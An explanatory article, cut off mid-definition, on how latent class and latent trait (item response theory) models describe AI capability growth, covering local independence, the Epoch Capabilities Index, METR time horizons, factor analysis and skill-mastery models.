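# Latent class and latent trait models of AI capability growth

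## Latent classes, latent traits and the data they describe

Latent class models and latent trait models are statistical models that explain patterns in test results by a variable nobody can observe directly. This variable is membership in one of a finite number of groups in a latent class model, and a position on a continuous scale in a latent trait model. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, developed both kinds of model in the twentieth century for people taking tests. Researchers now also fit them to the test results of AI models.

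The choice between latent class and latent trait models affects how one describes progress in AI. If an AI model either has a skill or lacks it, growth means gaining skills, and one would want to know which ones. If ability comes in degrees, growth is movement along a scale, and one would want to know how far and how fast. Reporting a plain percentage of right answers also assumes a theory of capability because, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, averaging over questions treats every question as equally informative.

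A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity or category that an analyst infers from a pattern of observed results. A *respondent* is whatever takes the test, which can be an AI model, a checkpoint (a saved copy of an AI model partway through training) or one training run. An *item* is usually one scored question or task, but in some indices, such as the continuous Epoch Capabilities Index, it is a whole benchmark.

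### One table, two explanations

Both kinds of analysis start from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Real tables are large. For example, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A table of six invented AI models and four invented items is enough to show the logic of both analyses.

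| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correct answers tend to occur together in these data, and that association needs an explanation. Both of the AI models that solve item 3 also solve item 1, whereas only two of the four that fail item 3 solve item 1.

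In a latent class explanation, A, B and C belong to a strong class and D, E and F to a weak one. Every AI model in the strong class solves item 1, whether or not it solves item 3, and no model in the weak class solves item 3. Once the class is known, the result on item 3 therefore doesn't help predict the result on item 1, so the two items are no longer associated. Under this explanation, A's perfect score is luck, because A, B and C all have the same chances and A happened to solve both of the harder items.

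A latent trait explanation puts the six on a line, with A at the top, then B and C, then D and E, and F at the bottom. Right answers on different items are correlated because a higher position raises the chance of success on every item. Under this explanation, A is somewhat better than B.

Under the class explanation, A and B are equally likely to solve a fifth item, but under the trait explanation, A is more likely to solve it. Four items are far too few to tell which explanation is correct.

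Both accounts assume *local independence*, which means that answers to different items are unrelated among respondents with the same value of the latent variable. The latent variable must therefore explain all the association between items. In the toy table, two classes explain all the association between items 1 and 3.

### The formulas

A latent class model has two sets of numbers: the share of respondents in each class, and the probability of each answer within each class. *Regularized Latent Class Analysis for Polytomous Item Responses* gives the general formula. For $C$ classes and $I$ items, the probability of a whole pattern of answers $x_1, \dots, x_I$ is

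$$P(x_1,\dots,x_I)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\prod_{i=1}^{I}P(X_i=x_i\mid c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$. The product over items is local independence in symbols: within a class, one simply multiplies the separate probabilities.

Suppose half of all AI models are strong and half are weak. Strong models solve items 1 and 2 with probability 0.9 each and items 3 and 4 with probability 0.6 each, while weak models solve them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. AI model B got the first three items right and the last one wrong. A strong model produces that pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.194, and a weak one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.014. Weighting each by one half and adding gives 0.104. The strong class contributes 93% of that total, so B belongs to the strong class with probability 0.93. An analyst with real data does not know the class shares and probabilities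 in advance, and typically looks for the values that make the observed table most probable.

The main family of latent trait models is item response theory. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives each respondent $m$ an *ability* $\theta_m$, a position on the continuous scale, and each item $i$ a *difficulty* $b_i$ on the same scale:

$$P(X_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

A respondent's chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Difficulty is the ability at which that chance is one half. One unit of ability above the difficulty raises the chance to 0.73, and one unit below lowers it to 0.27.

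Suppose items 1 and 2 have difficulty −1 and items 3 and 4 have difficulty +1. The best-fitting ability for B, with three right answers, is about 1.35, which implies a chance of 0.91 on each easy item and 0.59 on each hard one. For D, with one right answer, the best-fitting ability is about −1.35, and the chances are 0.41 and 0.09. These are almost exactly the probabilities assumed above for the strong and weak classes. The two models differ on A and F, which the Rasch model places further out on the line than B and D.

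The two-parameter logistic model adds a *discrimination* $a_i$ for each item:

$$P(X_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}},\qquad a_i>0.$$

Discrimination is the steepness of the curve, or how sharply an item separates respondents just above its difficulty from those just below. With a discrimination of 1, as in the Rasch model, a respondent one unit above the difficulty has a 0.73 chance of success, and a respondent one unit below has a 0.27 chance. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 0.95 and 0.05. As discrimination grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, where every respondent above the difficulty succeeds and everyone below it fails. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses, which makes sense for multiple-choice tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports fits of all three versions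 to 53 separate tables of language model answers.

Latent class and latent trait models are closely related. Replacing the sum over classes in the latent class formula with an integral over a continuous ability gives the usual formula for a latent trait model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, therefore treat latent class models as item response models with a discrete latent variable. They recommend classes for sorting respondents into groups and a continuous trait for giving them scores.

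### Where local independence fails

Results from AI models give good reason to doubt that a single ability explains all their answers. Under both the Rasch and the two-parameter formula, the more able of two respondents has the better chance of answering any given item correctly. Luo and colleagues compared two variants of the language model Mistral 7B whose total scores differed by only 17 of the 5,761 items. On one task, which asks for the humorous edit of a name, one variant outscored the other by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, but scored about 35 points lower when it was C. Their overall scores on the task were almost the same.

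Luo and colleagues picked that pair as an illustration, but the whole table shows the same pattern. They added a two-dimensional map to the Rasch formula, in which an AI model is more likely to answer an item correctly if the two are closer together on the map. Items with the same correct answer tended to land close together. In a navigation task, the 105 items with the answer "Yes" and the 145 with the answer "No" formed two separate clusters. So even among AI models of equal overall ability, success on one "Yes" item predicts success on another, which means that local independence does not hold given that single ability alone. This can change rankings considerably. When the researchers left the estimated effect of the correct answer out of the scores, two AI models whose totals differed by 14 items moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.

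Latent class models have the same problem. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* warns that if the classes don't fully explain the association between items, the estimates are biased and spurious extra classes tend to appear. An analyst could therefore mistake a shared tendency to answer "Yes" for a separate class of AI models.

Jo and Wilson go further and hold that current AI systems systematically violate these independence assumptions. An AI model's answers shift with phrasing, formatting and sampling settings, and the same few people usually write all of a benchmark's items in a similar style. A quirk of wording that makes an AI model fail one item will often make it fail many. This criticism applies equally to states and continuous abilities.

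### Discreteness, dimensions and the pace of growth

People debating AI capabilities often treat three separate questions as one: whether the latent variable is discrete or continuous, how many dimensions it has, and whether growth is smooth or sudden.

Whether latent variables are discrete or continuous is a separate question from how many there are. A researcher can describe an AI model by one continuous ability or by several, such as one for mathematics and one for language. A discrete description can likewise use one variable that sorts AI models into two classes, or several, as in a cognitive diagnosis model, which describes each AI model by the skills it has mastered. Finding several abilities or a single general factor is therefore no evidence of whether the latent variables are discrete or continuous.

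A common way to check how many dimensions underlie a set of answers is to compare eigenvalues, which measure how much of the joint variation each dimension accounts for. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the largest eigenvalue for 231 conceptual physics questions was 2.2 times the second largest when the data were right-or-wrong marks, and about 4 times when the data were probabilities. How dominant one dimension appears therefore depends partly on how the answers are recorded. Neither ratio helps determine whether that dimension is a continuum or a series of separate classes.

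The formulas above do not include time, so they allow ability to grow at any pace. Even a continuous ability can jump. Suppose an AI model's ability is −2.0, −1.9 and −1.8 at three successive checkpoints and 1.5 at the fourth. Its chance of solving an item of difficulty zero rises from 14% to 82% between the last two checkpoints. The ability is still continuous because it could have taken any value on the scale.

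Discrete skills, for their part, can add up to a smooth curve. Take a benchmark of $K$ items, each of which requires one all-or-nothing skill, and let $T_k$ be the moment in training when the AI model acquires skill $k$. Leaving slips and lucky guesses aside, the score at time $t$ is the share of skills acquired so far:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[T_k\le t],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the AI model has the skill by time $t$ and 0 otherwise. With 100 skills that arrive one at a time, no single step is larger than one percentage point. If most of them arrive around the middle of training and a few early or late, the score traces a familiar S-shaped curve. The same 100 skills can produce a cliff, however, if 60 of them wait on one missing prerequisite and arrive with it.

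Even a slow, steady rise in ability can look sudden on a particular item. On an item with difficulty zero and discrimination 10, a rise in ability from −0.3 to 0.3 takes the chance of success from 5% to 95%. Whether a benchmark curve rises smoothly or sharply is therefore only weak evidence of whether the underlying ability is continuous or a set of discrete states. Telling these apart requires item-level answers and a clear idea of whose growth is being studied.

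### Whose growth?

"Capability growth" may refer to successive released AI models, checkpoints within one training run, or repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Released models differ in size, data and design at once, and growth among them is a difference between respondents, whereas growth across checkpoints is change within one respondent. Repeated runs show how much the outcome of one training recipe depends on chance, including whether results at a given stage form one cluster or a bimodal distribution, with separate peaks for failed and successful runs.

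A statistical model that fits one of these populations need not fit another. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, makes the general argument for human beings. Psychologists usually test many people once, which shows how people differ but not whether any one person changes along the same dimension. For instance, a straight-line model of differences in height between people does not imply that a child grows in a straight line. The paper also cites simulations in which Peter Molenaar and others gave each simulated individual its own latent structure, some with one factor, some with two and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals very well, even when most of the individuals had some other structure.

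By the same reasoning, a single training run may not move along a scale that fits a few hundred released AI models, but some methods assume that it does. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a procedure that estimates item parameters on one set of language models and uses them to evaluate others during pretraining, the long first phase of training on text. If the items that are hard for checkpoints differ from those that were hard for the original set, the ability estimates will be inaccurate. The estimates also cannot rank items by difficulty if no model in the original set solved them.

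The populations also differ in independence. Item response theory normally treats respondents as independent of one another, as Chen and colleagues explain, but neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training history, and many released AI models are variants of the same parent. A thousand rows of checkpoints or models may therefore carry much less information than a thousand unrelated respondents would.

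Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether a 70% chance of solving an item means that John himself would succeed in 70 of 100 attempts, or that 70% of people with John's ability would succeed. Borsboom and colleagues call the link between these readings untestable, since testing it would require repeated trials with John's memory wiped in between. An evaluator can run such trials on an AI model by restarting it from the same weights with no record of earlier attempts, which is a great advantage over studying people. The advantage is smaller under some scoring methods. If the evaluator takes the option to which the AI model assigns the highest probability, the answer is normally the same every time, and a 70% chance can only describe a population of AI models. Developers can also save and test as many checkpoints as they like, so they can study change within a respondent directly rather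 than infer it from differences between respondents.

### What it means for a class or a trait to exist

The claim that AI models have a general ability, or fall into mastery states, can be realist or instrumentalist. A realist believes that the ability or state exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and that it helps cause the model's answers. It would presumably be some property of the trained network. An instrumentalist treats the latent variable only as a useful tool, for example for predicting results on new items or summarizing thousands of answers in a few numbers.

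Borsboom and colleagues argue that using latent variable models commits analysts to realism. Analysts speak of estimating a respondent's ability and calculate how far off the estimate might be, which makes sense only if the ability has a true value. They add that an instrumentalist cannot explain why the weights that latent variable theory gives to different items should be better than any others. Hood objected in 2013, as Peterson recounts in *Methodological empiricism*, that psychometricians need only accept that evidence can in principle justify a hypothesis about unobservable things, without committing themselves to the existence of any particular one.

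Good fit alone does not show that a latent variable is real. Borsboom and colleagues mention a 1978 demonstration in which a researcher scored people's coin tosses as if they were answers to items. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, though nobody would conclude that the participants differed in coin-tossing ability. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) also finds only mixed support for the idea that latent variables are common causes of people's answers. Realism does not require a single mechanism behind each trait, since one latent dimension can emerge from many distinct processes.

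An instrumentalist can use classes to decide whether an AI model needs extra safeguards and a continuous scale to track progress from year to year. A realist will think there is a fact about whether the underlying structure is categorical or continuous, even where test results don't settle it, and may look for it by other means, such as examining the network's internal workings. The answer need not be the same for every respondent. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016), a review of the same dispute in psychiatry, describes approaches under which a structure is continuous for some individuals and categorical for others. Similarly, an AI skill might emerge gradually in one training run and suddenly in another.

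## The case for continuous ability

The main argument for treating ability as continuous is that a single scale lets researchers compare AI models that have no benchmark in common, and forecast from a long series of measurements. Benchmarks for AI models tend to *saturate* within a few years at most, meaning that the best models score so close to 100% that the benchmark no longer separates them. Evaluators then move to harder benchmarks, so an AI model from 2023 and one from 2026 may not share any. Advocates also point to the scale's accuracy, since one number per AI model predicts scores on very different benchmarks fairly well.

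The leading example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the statistical model behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### How the index joins benchmarks together

The formula is that of the two-parameter logistic model, with a whole benchmark in the place of an item:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

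Here $C_m$ is the capability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. As with a single item, the expected score is 50% where capability equals difficulty. The slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination, reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise sharply once capability reaches that level.

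AI models that took different benchmarks can be compared through other models that took both. Suppose that benchmarks P and Q each have a slope of 1 and that P has difficulty 0. AI model Z scores 50% on P and 12% on Q. Its score on P puts its capability at 0, and its score on Q then puts Q's difficulty at 2, because σ(0 − 2) is 0.12. Model X took only P and scored 73%, so its capability is 1. Model Y took only Q and scored 50%, so its capability is 2. Y is one unit ahead of X, though they answered none of the same questions, and its expected score on P is 88%. With real data the slopes are also unknown, so linking two benchmarks requires several AI models that took both.

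Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap.

They then used least-squares fitting, which looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make

$$\sum_{(m,b)}\Big(y_{mb}-\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)\Big)^2$$

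as small as possible, where $y_{mb}$ is the actual score and the sum covers only the filled cells. The algorithm starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total error. A small added penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

This procedure does not determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps, and therefore all the expected scores, unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both the origin and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The public index uses a more convenient scale on which Claude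 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

### A worked prediction

Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 points on the public scale and a slope of 0.21. For an AI model with an ECI of 150, 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) is 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−0.966), or 72%.

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08, so the same AI model should score 59% on it. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The best AI models have recently gained 14 points a year, and at that pace the climb would take roughly one year on ARC-AGI and two and a half on WeirdML.

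### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by calculating R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predicted scores account for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They had used the same scores for the fit, so these figures measure how well one number per AI model summarizes existing results rather than how well it predicts new ones.

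A more demanding check used a measurement from outside the index. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates each AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the AI models with a known horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85. The fitted relation, with the horizon in minutes, is

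$$\text{horizon}=e^{\,3.69\,C_m-4.58},$$

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough data for the same exercise on their own, and their median R² was 0.62. One of them, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, reached 0.97, but on only about ten AI models. The combined scale thus predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does, which is what one would expect if the benchmarks all partly measure the same thing.

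A numerical scale also allows calculations that class labels do not. Ho and colleagues related capability to the amount of computation used in training, within three families of AI models whose members shared a training recipe. From this they estimated how much of the progress at the frontier came from better methods rather than more computing power. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no reduction to fiftyfold, mainly because the effect of extra computation on capability differs among the three families.

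### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index, as Álvarez and Barry (2026) describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method keeps the logistic formula but uses the data and weak starting assumptions to calculate a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, rather than a single best-fitting set. The published ECI is the average of an AI model's range, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale, so they have no interval, and the ranges for all other AI models describe their positions relative to those two.

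The revision also changes how much each prediction error counts. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same way wherever it occurs. In the new method, actual scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, around the expected score $\mu$. Its standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the amount of noise in benchmark $b$ at an expected score of 50%. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, scores typically stray by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, by 6 when it is 90%, and by only 2 when it is 99%. A five-point miss is unremarkable in the middle of the range and strong evidence near the top.

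One practical gain is that Epoch AI can now give the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Changing the method moved scores by only about one point on average among AI models stronger than GPT-4.

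The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. The ECI is sensitive to this choice, according to Tim H's post *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). In the formula, with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to one 44 points above it. Other results limit the effect on the capability estimate, but the rounding rule for a saturated benchmark can still shift it.

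### The frontier trend

When Ho and colleagues plotted the AI models that were the most capable at release, the points lay close to a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Nothing in the formula forces capability to grow at a steady pace, because the fit uses neither release dates nor computing power. The ten most capable AI models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so at that pace their developers were only four or five months apart.

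A later analysis by Epoch AI, from September 2026, fits two lines on the public scale. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since they first appeared in September 2024. Determining whether this was a true acceleration requires separate tests, but all 13 record-setting reasoning models in the analysis lie within about two points of their line. The table shows some of them, followed by the current record.

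| AI model | Release | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

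The last row is a forecast, because the line uses no AI model released after June. The line gave a 90% interval of about 164 to 174 for a record-setting AI model released on November 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The new record is at the upper edge of the forecast interval. Epoch AI revised its method between the forecast and the result, so we can't conclude much from whether the record falls just inside or just outside the interval.

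These forecasts extend a trend without explaining it. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, would have somewhat underestimated the following year's progress. Still, the continuous approach has the advantage of producing definite forecasts that can turn out wrong. A list of mastered skills can't be used to forecast progress without a model of how quickly new skills arrive.

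### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon is a continuous scale with a unit anyone can understand, whereas an ECI of 174 means little by itself. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, and time skilled people doing them. They then have each AI model attempt the tasks repeatedly and estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer.

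Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as an application of item response theory. If $h_m$ is the horizon of AI model $m$ and $t$ is the human time for a task, METR's original formula can take the form

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta_m(\log_2 h_m-\log_2 t)\big).$$

The logarithm of the horizon represents ability, and the logarithm of the time humans take represents difficulty. The main change from an ordinary latent trait model is that METR measures difficulty by timing humans instead of inferring it from the AI models' answers. For example, if an AI model has a horizon of one hour and an invented slope of 0.6 per doubling, its chance of success on a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon, is σ(−1.2), or 23%. On a 15-minute task, its chance is 77%.

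Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public AI models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, AI models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

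The same update included tasks that call for judgment, where AI models are improving but remain weaker. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff rated none of them useful, as Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. AI models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI model can do 27 hours of any kind of work.

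In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian criticised the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this collection is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

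Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty, which human time only partly predicts. Tasks from the same family can be harder or easier than their length suggests, and repeated attempts by one AI model at one task can succeed or fail together more often than ability and difficulty imply. The statistical model allows for these violations of local independence but is still a latent trait model. Nguyen and Fithian also accept that horizons have grown exponentially, since release dates play no part in estimating them.

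The human times are uncertain. METR typically had about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it relied on an expert's figure because successful timings were missing or unusable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less secure. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The growth rate is less sensitive because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited faster workers for the harder tasks, which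 would change the growth rate.

### One ability or several?

Both the ECI and the time horizon reduce an AI model to one number. Researchers commonly check whether that is reasonable with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between benchmark scores by a small number of continuous variables called factors. With a single factor, the standardized score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

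$$z_{mb}=\lambda_b F_m+\varepsilon_{mb},$$

where $F_m$ is the AI model's position on the factor, $\lambda_b$ is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly it depends on the factor, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is everything else. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings.

A factor analysis of 156 AI models attributed 75% of the variance in their benchmark scores to one factor. If all loadings were equal, each would be about 0.87, and any two benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.75. A general factor this strong helps explain why the ECI works as well as it does.

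The share of variance that the largest dimension explains depends on which AI models are in the sample. Suppose ten benchmarks each measure general ability plus something specific, and the specific part has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 in the sample, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.8, and the largest dimension explains 82% of the total variance. If the sample contains only AI models of similar ability, so that general ability has a variance of 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 55%, even though ability affects scores in the same way. A sample that mixes tiny models from 2023 with the latest ones will tend to show a stronger general factor than one limited to the frontier. A 2026 study reports that the general factor among AI models has both risen and fallen. Changes in the range of models tested are one possible reason.

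Other work finds more than one dimension. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, in which two components explain most of the variance. The first corresponds roughly to the ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues found some signs of this pattern in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

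Specialised AI models are the most obvious problem for a single scale. In the data behind an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI lists two small models, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, each with an ECI of about 104. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Falcon-40B scored 25% and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 66%. No slope or difficulty could make the formula fit both scores. Frontier models show milder differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, under the fit then in use, Astra had an overall ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall ECI, 164, but a higher one for software engineering, 167. Which of the two is more capable therefore depends on the task.

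Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised AI model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. It addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which still measure ability on a continuous scale. A mathematics score of 170 means that an AI model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

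None of these results tests whether ability is continuous, which is a separate question from how many dimensions it has. Factor analysis assumes from the start that $F_m$ can take any value, and a population made up of a few classes can produce the same correlations.

### The arbitrary unit

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics can reply that this equality comes from the choice of formula. With a slope of 1, the expected score can be written in another way:

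$$\sigma(C-D)=\frac{e^{C}}{e^{C}+e^{D}}=\frac{u}{u+v},$$

where $u=e^{C}$ and $v=e^{D}$. One could just as well call $u$ the AI model's capability. Every expected score would be the same, and so would the order of the AI models. But a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in $C$ is a 73% increase each year in $u$, which is exponential growth. The same works for other slopes, with $u$ and $v$ raised to the power of the slope. No set of benchmark scores can show which version is the right one, so the straight line in the table is a fact about progress *on the logistic scale*.

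This objection doesn't affect rankings, expected benchmark scores or forecasts of those scores, which are the same on either scale. It does rule out the claim that AI models became more capable by equal amounts each year regardless of the scale used. Tying the scale to human time doesn't solve the problem. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, but human time has the same ambiguity, since one can count minutes or doublings. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch also shows that equal multiples of human time don't always mean equal gains for an AI model.

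Scores can also change without any change in the AI models, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 in *The Epoch Brief*. Small differences between AI models are best compared within a single release of the index.

### Averages instead of answers

The ECI uses average scores on whole benchmarks, whereas item response theory uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to cover as many kinds of task as possible, and for many benchmarks only averages are published. One drawback is that the weights depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions count about twice as much in the fit, even though the answers are the same. Developers can also inflate a model's estimated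 capability by training with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the gap between those and proprietary models may be larger than the index suggests.

Item-level data would help with the weighting, and Ho and colleagues recommend collecting them. These data matter even more for determining whether ability is continuous. An ECI-style prediction of 72% on ARC-AGI could mean that the AI model has a 72% chance of solving each puzzle, or that it always solves 72% of the puzzles and never solves the rest.

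The formula fits both cases equally well, because all-or-nothing puzzles, like all-or-nothing skills, can add up to a smooth curve. If the capabilities at which puzzles flip from failure to success follow a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution with centre $D_b$ and spread $1/\alpha_b$, the share of puzzles solved is exactly $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))$.

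## The case for discrete mastery states

If an AI model always solves some puzzles and never solves the others, its percentage score is less informative than a list of the puzzles it can solve, or of the skills behind them. People who favour discrete mastery states want evaluations to produce such a list.

In *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue, partly on practical grounds, that an overall average doesn't help a hospital choose an AI model for oncology or cardiology, or decide where an expert must check its work. A model with an excellent average may still have a dangerous gap in one specialty. Regulators, too, need to know which specialties a model is fit for.

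Two models with the same total score can also have different skills. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 30 AI models on accounting and finance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k both scored 84%, but Gemini was stronger on leases and contingencies, and Doubao was stronger on long-term investment and financing decisions. Taken alone, this result supports using several latent variables but doesn't show that they should be discrete.

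The argument for discreteness rests on tasks that need every component skill at once. If a task needs five skills, an AI model with four of them may do no better than one with none. The first model's average across the five skills is 80%, but this is a poor guide to how it will do on the task, because performance depends on a yes-or-no condition, whether the model has all five skills.

### The DINA model

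A cognitive diagnosis model expresses this view statistically. It is a latent class model in which each class is a *skill profile*, a row of ones and zeros showing which skills a respondent has mastered. *A Tensor-EM Method for Large-Scale Latent Class Analysis with Binary Responses* (Zeng, Gu and Xu, 2021) describes such models as restricted latent class models. The restriction comes from the Q-matrix, a table of ones and zeros showing which skills each item requires.

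In the DINA model, whose name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", a respondent is ready for an item only with all the skills it requires. Let $\alpha_{mk}$ be 1 if respondent $m$ has mastered skill $k$, and let $q_{ik}$ be 1 if item $i$ requires it. Then

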